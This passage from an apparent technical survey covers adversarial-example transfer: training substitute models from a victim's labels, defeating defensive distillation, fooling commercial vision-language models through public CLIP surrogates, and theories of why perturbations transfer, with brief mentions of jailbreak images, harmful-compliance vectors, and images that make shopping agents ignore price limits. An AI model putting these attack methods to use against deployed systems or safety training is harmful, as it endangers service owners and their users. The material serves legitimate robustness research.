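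Their targeted perturbations always worked on the network used to make them, but the matching rate on any other network was at most 4%, and larger perturbations did not help. Attacking four networks together raised the matching rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model they knew nothing about. The researchers judged its labels close to the target for 2% of images made with one surrogate and 18% of those made with four.

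These perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 30 levels, nearly twice the maximum under a budget of 16. The 2026 benchmark used that smaller budget, and averaging four surrogates produced the chosen label on at most 0.9% of images for any of the nine victims outside the ensemble. The winners of the 2017 contest's targeted track saw no transfer in their own trials, so they attacked several widely used public models directly. They scored 0.40, against 0.20 for the best baseline, presumably because many defences were built from those models. Every targeted entry failed completely against at least one defence.

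More recent methods do better, at least against ordinary networks. The benchmark gives targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
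| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

SU optimises the perturbation on the whole image and on a random crop, and overfits badly to the surrogate. Everywhere places the target in many regions of the image at once. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations at each step, had the highest average, although it was designed for untargeted attacks.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, OPS produced the chosen label on 36% to 70% of images across the five defences, but on only 13% to 34% across the seven ordinary networks. OPS is therefore a clear exception to their conclusion that all these attacks have limited effect on defences.

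## Attacking a hidden model through a surrogate

Most transfer tests use a surrogate trained on the same images as the victim. An outsider attacking a company's classifier may not have those images, or any large labelled collection like them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) solved this problem by using the victim to label training data for the surrogate, which they call a substitute. Their attacker knows roughly what the classifier is for and can submit inputs, but sees only the predicted label, not the probabilities.

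### Training a substitute on the victim's labels

An attacker who could submit every possible input would learn everything about the victim's behaviour, but even a small grey image has far too many versions. Random noise is no use either. When Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on noise labelled by the victim, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the real inputs. They therefore start from a few realistic inputs and build outwards:

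1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit, and choose a type of network that suits the task.
2. Submit each picture to the victim and record the label.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled pictures.
4. For each picture, calculate the slopes of the substitute's output for the victim's label with respect to the pixels. Make a new picture by moving every pixel by a fixed step λ in the direction of its slope's sign.
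5. Add the new pictures to the set, which doubles its size, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the perturbed images to the victim. Papernot and colleagues call step 4 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes used in their earlier saliency attack. The calculation resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to choose informative queries. Labels are most useful where the substitute's output changes quickly, because they help to locate the victim's decision boundaries, where its answer switches from one class to another.

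The substitute has to imitate these boundaries, because a perturbation that crosses only the substitute's boundary doesn't change the victim's output. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate, as the two-pixel classifier from the opening section shows. That classifier outputs "lit" when 4x₁ − 3x₂ is greater than 1, so it correctly labels the image (0.6, 0.4) "lit". Suppose a crude substitute outputs "lit" only when x₁ − x₂ is greater than 0.25. It mislabels this image, where the difference is 0.2, but its boundary is tilted only about 8 degrees from the victim's and its slopes have the same signs. An FGSM step of 0.05 away from "lit" therefore gives (0.55, 0.45) whichever model it is computed on, and the victim labels that image "dark".

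Papernot and colleagues found similar agreement in real networks. The signs of the substitute's and the victim's gradients matched far more often than by chance, mainly on the central pixels where the digits are, and the agreement grew over the rounds.

### Tests on digits and traffic signs

MetaMind was an online service that trained and hosted neural networks for its users. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw the classifier's design or weights. They then trained two substitutes for six rounds with λ = 0.1, one starting from 150 MNIST test digits and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

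| Seed set | Substitute's accuracy | Perturbed digits the victim misclassified (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST digits | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The trackpad result is more informative because this attacker needed no images from the victim's dataset. The attacker's substitute model was 14 points less accurate than the other substitute, but the attack's success rate was only 5.5 points lower. Without an attack, the victim misclassified about 5% of digits. But a perturbation of ε = 0.3 is visible, and the victim's errors were uneven. At ε = 0.25, for example, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s.

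The researchers next attacked a network they had trained themselves to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Three substitutes with accuracies of 60% to 71% produced perturbed signs that the network misclassified 64% to 69% of the time at ε = 0.3. The least accurate substitute, which started from 500 signs instead of 1,000, did at least as well as the others. The researchers had rescaled the sign images by their standard deviation, so this ε is not the same perturbation budget as on the digits.

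Papernot and colleagues also tried nine substitute designs against one digit classifier, with an ε of 0.4. The six with convolutional layers fooled the victim on 61% to 76% of digits, and the best of them had the same design as the victim. The three without convolutional layers fooled it on 43% to 54%. An attacker would clearly benefit from choosing a type of model that suits the task, although the researchers say that the choice of design has a limited effect.

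### Fewer queries, and two commercial services

Because the set doubles every round, an attacker who starts with n seed pictures needs n · 2^ρ labels after ρ rounds. With 100 seed pictures, that is 6,400 labels after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Requesting that many may exceed a service's quota or alert its owner.

Papernot and colleagues reduced the number with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker runs the first σ rounds as before. In each later round, it extends only κ randomly chosen pictures, so the total becomes

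n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, this gives 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, or 69% fewer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues also reversed the direction of the step λ every three rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. Their substitute network gave the same labels as the victim network 78% of the time with the original method, 89% with the reversals, and 83% with both the reversals and the reduced queries.

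They then attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. Each was about 92% accurate. The substitutes were either neural networks or logistic regression models. Each cell in the table shows the share of perturbed digits that the victim misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression |
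|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both changes | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400, original method | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Using fewer queries made the attack only slightly less effective, and against Google the logistic regression substitute did better with 2,000 queries than with 6,400. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic regression substitute worked so well after 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method. Retraining the Google model on adversarial examples didn't help. Attacks using a new substitute fooled it on 94.2% of digits after three rounds and on all of them after six.

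These tests show that an attacker can succeed without knowing what kind of model a service uses. But the task had only ten classes, the researchers had supplied the victims' training data, and the seeds came from the same dataset. The victims were also weak for MNIST, on which ordinary networks reach about 99% accuracy. The tests give little evidence of how many queries an attacker would need to imitate a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes.

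### Defensive distillation and masked gradients

Substitutes also defeat some defences, because these make the victim's gradients useless to an attacker without moving its decision boundaries much. The classic example is defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks also defeated. Distillation was originally used to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. Papernot and four colleagues adapted it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), hoping to make a network's output change more smoothly around its training images.

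In defensive distillation, both networks have the same design, and the second learns from the first one's probabilities. The first network might give an image of a digit 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which carries more information than the label "7" alone. During training the defender divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, and afterwards sets T back to 1.

Removing the division by T produces most of the apparent protection, because the gradients then round to zero. Suppose there are two classes, T is 100, and the correct class leads by 5 after the division. Its probability is then 0.993, and the loss still has a usable slope. Without the division, the lead is 500 and the other class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. Dividing every logit by the same number never changes which one is largest, so the network gives the same answers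 at T = 1 as at T = 100, and its boundaries are in the same places.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put the division by the temperature back while computing the attack. With this and two other small changes, Papernot's saliency attack made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though Carlini and Wagner warn that they had tuned it for distilled networks. In their longer paper, they found that the temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find, although raising it made older attacks fail more often.

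This is another case of gradient masking, which had already hampered attacks on PDF filters in 2013. A substitute avoids it by learning the victim's decision boundaries from the victim's labels through ordinary training, so its own gradients work normally. Papernot and colleagues tested this on digit networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when computed on the victims but succeeded at every temperature when computed on substitutes.

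Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker doesn't need the victim's labels. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting the margin κ in their attack to require a confident misclassification. Nearly all the examples transferred to another ordinary network at a margin of 20, and to a distilled network at 40. They recommended testing any proposed defence with confident examples from an undefended model. They could not explain why FGSM computed directly on a distilled network still fails after the attacker divides the logits, a result also discussed in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016).

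Transfer can therefore expose a misleading evaluation. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one working through a surrogate, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists any exception as a sign of gradient masking. Other signs are gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones, and attacks with unlimited perturbation budgets that don't always succeed. In one example, Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with an ε of 0.15 and attacked it with an ε of 0.4. Direct FGSM succeeded on 43% of digits, and FGSM through a surrogate on 71%. For a network trained with an ε of 0.3, the direct attack did better, with 30% against 10% for the surrogate.

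*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients: it can include steps that have no correct gradient, add randomness, or make the computation so deep that gradients vanish or explode. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. The defence it examined had a loss surface full of spikes, and much of the spikiness disappeared when the researchers switched off the random processing of the input.

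### Public models as surrogates

Attackers now rarely have to train a surrogate, because they can download capable models. For systems that describe images or answer questions about them, the usual surrogate is a version of CLIP, a public model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the image and caption match. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open systems LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the CLIP version that attackers most often choose as a surrogate. An attacker who uses it against these systems already has the image-processing part of the model, so calling the attack black-box overstates its difficulty.

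Commercial systems keep their designs secret, and early attacks on them often failed. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the failed attacks spread their perturbations almost evenly over the image, with little recognisable detail. About 20% of the victim models' descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The paper's attack tries to make a system describe a target image instead of the one it receives. At each step, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture, enlarges it, and changes the pixels to move the crop's CLIP embedding closer to the target's.

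Matching whole images instead of crops brought the altered picture closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, another case of overfitting to the surrogate. With three CLIP models as surrogates, Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They also tested Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but the 90% figure doesn't cover those.

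*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a surrogate may focus on parts of an image that the victim largely ignores. The attack covers patches of the image, asks an open model to describe what is left, and finds which patches change the answer most. It then allocates more of its perturbation budget to those patches, using gradients from several families of public models. It succeeded on up to 93% of images against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying the victim while computing the perturbation.

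Other results are lower. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a success rate of about 67% on both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o with a single open surrogate, ALBEF. Its attack only had to make the caption a poor match for the picture, which is easier than producing a chosen description. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies pictures that make AI agents ignore price limits. Perturbations made with either of two surrogates alone worked on GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Using both together raised this to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%.

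The paper's rounded figures also show how much such attacks depend on shared components. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on the CLIP version used as a reference, but 39% and 45% of the time on two image encoders from outside the CLIP family. High success on one commercial system is therefore weak evidence that an attack will succeed on another, especially as the papers define success differently.

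### Surrogates that are themselves defended

Most transfer benchmarks, including the one by Wang and colleagues, compute perturbations on undefended networks, even when the victim has a defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether this underestimates the attacker. They ran nine attacks on 163 victims, using 18 other models as surrogates. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives error rates averaged over the nine attacks, and its last row uses a defended surrogate of medium strength.

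| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended victims | CIFAR-10, defended victims | ImageNet, undefended victims | ImageNet, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Attackers do better when their surrogate matches the victim. With undefended surrogates, the best attack raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 percentage points, from 12.28% to 16.89%. With a defended surrogate, the best attack raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the increase was 3.67 points with undefended surrogates and 7.89 points with a defended one, 2.15 times as much. The 7.89-point increase assumes that the defender sometimes deploys an undefended model to keep the attacker uncertain. Against defended ImageNet models alone, the best attack added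 8.07 points.

Earlier tests understated the threat, but the large ratios are relative to small starting numbers. Under the strongest of these attacks, the defended CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of images correctly. Attacks transferred about as well from weakly defended surrogates as from strongly defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues also calculated that, for a given attack, a defender loses at most about one percentage point by revealing whether a model has a defence, so keeping this secret adds little protection.

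### Attacks that only query the victim

An attacker can also find a perturbation without a surrogate by querying the victim model. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the scores a service returns, from decision-based attacks, which use only the label. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly and use the change in the answer to estimate the slope for that pixel. Estimating a full gradient this way takes about 150,000 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. With labels alone, the attacker learns nothing from a small change unless it moves the image across a decision boundary. Lowd and Meek's spam attacks were early examples of the label-only approach.

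Papernot and colleagues compared their method with two other attacks that rely on queries. An earlier attack on malware detectors used a genetic algorithm to alter files, and took six days to find 500 that evaded detection. It needed the detector's probabilities, which a service can withhold. Another attack, meant to recover a model's exact weights, took 108,200 queries to extract the 2,225 weights of a small network. Papernot and colleagues needed only 2,000 queries to train a substitute with more than 100,000 weights, because they only wanted an approximate copy. They could then perturb any number of images on their own computer without further queries.

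Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. Companies usually guard their weights, which rules out white-box attacks, and a service can limit queries. A transfer attack contacts the victim only to deliver the altered image. This reasoning fits closed commercial services, but many models in use have public weights, so anyone can attack them directly. Query limits are also less of an obstacle than they seem. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries across several accounts, and their attack on Amazon's service needed only 800 queries.

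With pure transfer, the attacker cannot tell in advance whether a perturbation will work. A few queries to the victim can help. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found the victim's sensitive patches using its own descriptions rather than an open model's, their best success rate rose from 93% to 97%. On these figures, a strict query limit would have lowered their success rate only slightly.

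## Why perturbations transfer between models

A surrogate attack works only if the same small change causes errors in two separately trained models. Random noise of the same size hardly transfers, so the models must have something more specific in common. Researchers have looked for this common property in the models' weights, decision boundaries, training data, and shared pixel inputs.

### Similar weights

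Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation, extending their linear account of adversarial examples. They argued that a perturbation fools a nearly linear model if it is large enough and points broadly along the model's gradient, even if it is not the best perturbation. They also argued that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, even from different training images, because a learning method that generalises must find roughly the same function whichever sample it gets. A perturbation that fools one model should therefore also fool another.

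In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesized that the neural networks of the time all resembled a linear classifier trained on the same data. This would explain why different models often give an altered image the same wrong label. If the models had merely overfitted, there would be no reason to expect their errors to match on images unlike any in the training data.

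"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015) proposes that perturbations transfer because neural networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier. The paper's test used MNIST digits perturbed to fool a deep maxout network, which were then given to a linear softmax classifier and a much less linear radial basis function (RBF) network. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap came from the models' different error rates. On digits that both the maxout network and the other model got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

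The 30-point gap supports the linear explanation, but the RBF figure is surprisingly high, since choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement only 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. Some of the agreement may also come from the digits themselves, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all the mistakes that transfer.

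The hypothesis had less support on photographs. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another for most images, even among three ResNets that differed mainly in depth. If the networks all resembled one linear classifier, their gradients would point the same way.

But a cosine near zero does not rule out a small overlap. Two random directions in an image with 150,528 values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would be ten times the chance level and still look like zero in a table. An attacker could use a small overlap by taking a longer step. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues, who found that perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 brightness levels fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly, and that the ones that transferred well were more than ten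 times as large.

### Close boundaries and shared directions

Two models can have different gradients at an image and still have decision boundaries at about the same distance from it. If the boundaries are much closer to each other than to the image, a perturbation that goes slightly past the first will usually cross the second as well.

Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of an anemone fish. They moved it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and plotted each network's predicted label across the resulting plane. The regions of correct predictions had nearly the same outline for all five networks. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified the image as "orange". Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong predictions inside its correct region. A perturbation that ends in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why very small perturbations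 transfer badly.

The plots also suggest why one-step targeted attacks fail. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane, so the attacker's chosen label was usually absent. All of this comes from a single photograph, though.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between models' decision boundaries over the whole MNIST test set. From each digit, they moved towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, and towards a random input that the model classified differently, and recorded where each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the first model's boundary. For logistic regression, the boundary was about 4 away from the digit in the direction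 of another class, and other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary.

For two neural networks, the first network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second's was 0.32 from the first. An L₂ perturbation of about 2 should therefore often fool both networks, and the attack used a perturbation of 5. Training the second network on perturbed images, known as adversarial training, raised the gap to 0.63, still far too small to stop a perturbation of 5. The gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, probably because of how the researchers' version handled ten classes.

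Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker could use. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as the attack needs. A step of the same length in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2 is then enough. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions with the gradient add up to at most 1, so at most 25 of these directions can work (25 × 0.04 = 1). In general, if an attack needs only a fraction α of the loss increase from the gradient step, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions work, limited by the number of pixels.

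| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The first two columns are averages per digit, and the last two are for random combinations of the directions found. The more directions two models are vulnerable in, the more likely they are to share some. But a perturbation of 5 changes each MNIST pixel by about 46 brightness levels on average (root mean square), which is easy to see, and the convolutional networks shared few directions even at that size. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that when an attacker is confined to a subspace of such directions, the distance to the boundary increases with each added dimension,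 mostly over the first few. The extra directions are therefore weaker than the first.

These measurements show that models' boundaries are close but not why. Tramèr and colleagues found one possible cause in the data. Without using a model, they moved each 3 and 7 in MNIST away from the average image of its own class and towards that of the other, by an L₂ distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The correct labels were still obvious to a person, although some images contained a faint trace of the other digit.

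They proved that the shift must make a model misclassify some inputs if the model's final layer relies enough on the difference between the class averages and its earlier layers preserve that difference. On this task, every linear or quadratic model that failed the first condition was inaccurate, so any accurate linear or quadratic model must share this weakness. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, but still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

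The same paper reports a case where transfer fails. The researchers trained a linear and a quadratic model on 3s and 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot compute a product, so it ignored them. The quadratic model relied on them, and changing the pixels' signs fooled it but had no effect on the linear model. The linear model's adversarial examples also no longer fooled the quadratic one. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, so two models can be vulnerable without perturbations transferring between them.

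### Predictive but fragile features

The example with the two pixels suggests that perturbations transfer when models rely on the same patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT, generalizes this argument. Image collections contain patterns that predict the label but go unnoticed by people, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Classifiers learn whatever patterns predict the label, so separately trained classifiers learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern can therefore fool all the classifiers that use it.

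*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) restates the definitions of useful and robustly useful features. A feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when y · f(x) is well above zero on average. It is robustly useful when the average stays above zero after an attacker adds to each image the perturbation δ, within a fixed budget, that makes y · f(x + δ) as small as possible. For example, a feature with an average of 0.8 is useful, but if the attacker can always lower y · f(x) by 1, the average under attack is −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

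The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain real information about the classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that a person would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

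With randomly chosen target classes, the second classifier correctly classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 87.9%. These results suggest that the perturbations contain useful information about real images and are not just quirks of the first classifier.

In a stricter version, every image of a class received the same target, the next class in the list, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that linked a dog's visible shape with the next class would get real dogs wrong. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine ImageNet classes, so it must have relied heavily on patterns in the perturbations.

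Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training several network designs on the strict version of the data. Those that then scored higher on the clean test set were also easier to fool with perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-50. This would be expected if transfer depends on how readily a design picks up the same fragile patterns, but the experiment shows only a correlation across a handful of designs.

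Distill published comments on the paper, with replies, collected by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that some robust features could have leaked into the version of the experiment with random targets and helped the second classifier. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that this was possible, but pointed out that the stricter version controls for it, because robust features there lead to wrong answers.

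Another commenter, Eric Wallace, left the images unaltered and paired them with a trained model's wrong labels. A new model trained on these pairs also did well on the real test set. He argued that any labels from a trained model pass on some of what it has learned, as in the distillation described earlier. If so, the experiment with perturbed images shows that perturbations carry information from the first classifier, but it is less clear that this information consists of distinct features.

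In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new classifier did not learn to recognise real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a single model. This limits the claim about features but fits the explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a classifier learn to recognise real images. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

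*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts this distinction and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". It also confirms that a network can learn fragile features even when the sturdy features in the same images point to a different label.

### Shared inputs, private representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that a perturbation of the input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input, and models with similar training compute similar functions of it. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, called a representation. A perturbation added to a representation should not transfer unless the two networks' representations happen to be aligned, because each network encodes its inputs in its own way.

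They prove this for a simple case. A model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation and the weights w turn it into an output. Kernel regression has this form, and so does a network with its last layer written separately. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of x changes both outputs by the same amount.

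Adding the same perturbation δ to both models' representations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ. The simplest example where they differ is a pair of networks that are identical except that two internal units have swapped places. If the first network's output depends only on the first unit, the second network's output depends only on the second unit, so perturbing the first unit doesn't change the second network's output.

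Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation of a representation with H numbers. The second model's change in output, as a fraction of the first's, averages zero and has a typical size of √(2/(πH)). For H = 512, the typical size is 3.5%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction for the attacker.

The experiments tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Each attack applied a single perturbation to 20 images of one class to make the network assign them to a chosen wrong class. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks as on the ones they were computed on. Perturbations of the internal layers worked equally well on the networks they were computed on but rarely transferred, except occasionally at the first layer, where the networks had the least opportunity to diverge. Attacking up to seven networks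 at once did not help. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and on a 0-to-1 pixel scale even the smallest allows a change of about 64 brightness levels, so the pixel attacks were far from subtle.

Language models gave similar results. Researchers inserted continuous vectors directly into one model to make it comply with harmful requests. These vectors mostly failed on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for unrelated models. Some unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a second measure, centred kernel alignment. Transfer can fail despite such high scores because the measure ignores rotations, and according to the proof a rotation is enough to stop transfer.

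Models that take both images and text are the hardest case for the argument. Two 2024 studies found that images built to bypass one such model's safety training did not work on other models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts on these systems like a perturbation of the representation, because a small adapter network translates it into the language model's internal format, and each system has its own adapter. When they optimised a perturbation of the adapter's output, it did transfer.

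But all these systems take pixels as input, and the proof shows that perturbations of a shared input transfer between models that compute the same function. So the argument must be that the systems compute different functions of images, which is a claim about training and not about where the attacker intervenes. The previous section also described images, computed on public CLIP models, that made several commercial systems describe the wrong picture. Those attacks did not aim to bypass safety training, but they show that image perturbations can transfer between such systems.

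The proof also assumes what the other explanations are meant to account for. Two accurate models agree on ordinary images because both are mostly right, but nothing guarantees that they will give the same wrong label to a perturbed image that both misclassify.

### Where the explanations predict different things

If aligned weights caused most transfer, the cosine between two models' gradients would predict it, but Liu and colleagues' results on photographs are evidence against this. If transfer happens because models' decision boundaries lie close together, it should rise as a perturbation goes further past the surrogate's boundary, and it does. However, this explanation doesn't account for which models will have close boundaries. If fragile features are the cause, transfer should depend on the models' training data and objectives. Perturbations should then transfer poorly between two networks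 with the same design if training made them rely on different features.

Adversarially trained networks provide a test, since their training penalises reliance on anything a small perturbation can reverse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using only images that all the models in the test classified correctly. PGD perturbations made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Six attacks designed or adapted to transfer did little better. Both networks had the same architecture, so a shared architecture is not enough to make perturbations transfer.

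Adversarially trained networks share weaknesses with one another. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs and ran a transfer attack with a budget of 16 brightness levels. The table shows accuracy on perturbed ImageNet photographs, averaged over four surrogates and eight victims. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
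|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The 36 adversarially trained networks classified only 50% to 72% of clean photographs correctly, and the paper doesn't mention removing images that the victim already misclassified. Within the last column, changing the surrogates lowers accuracy by 35 points, which errors on clean images cannot explain. But the perturbation budget was eight times the one used in training, so these networks had not been trained to withstand perturbations that large.

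Under stricter conditions, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at a much smaller scale. PGD perturbations transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers on an average of 5.8% of images. But even direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images, so transferred perturbations succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as direct ones. They also mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps overlapped consistently between adversarially trained networks, but had almost nothing in common when either network in a pair was an ordinary one.

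"Strong transfer" between robust models is thus strong relative to how hard they are to attack. The overlap fits the features explanation, because networks that have lost the fragile features have fewer patterns left to use and are more likely to use the same ones. In Awad and colleagues' example, a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network's answer depended mostly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's depended mostly on feather texture and patches of background.

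Wang and colleagues warn that a perturbation budget of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to cause errors even if the models share no weakness. At that budget, PGD perturbations from an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers on 78.5% of images, while perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers on 6.2%. Size alone cannot explain the difference. The Swin-B perturbations may have disrupted visible parts of the object, which every classifier uses to some degree.

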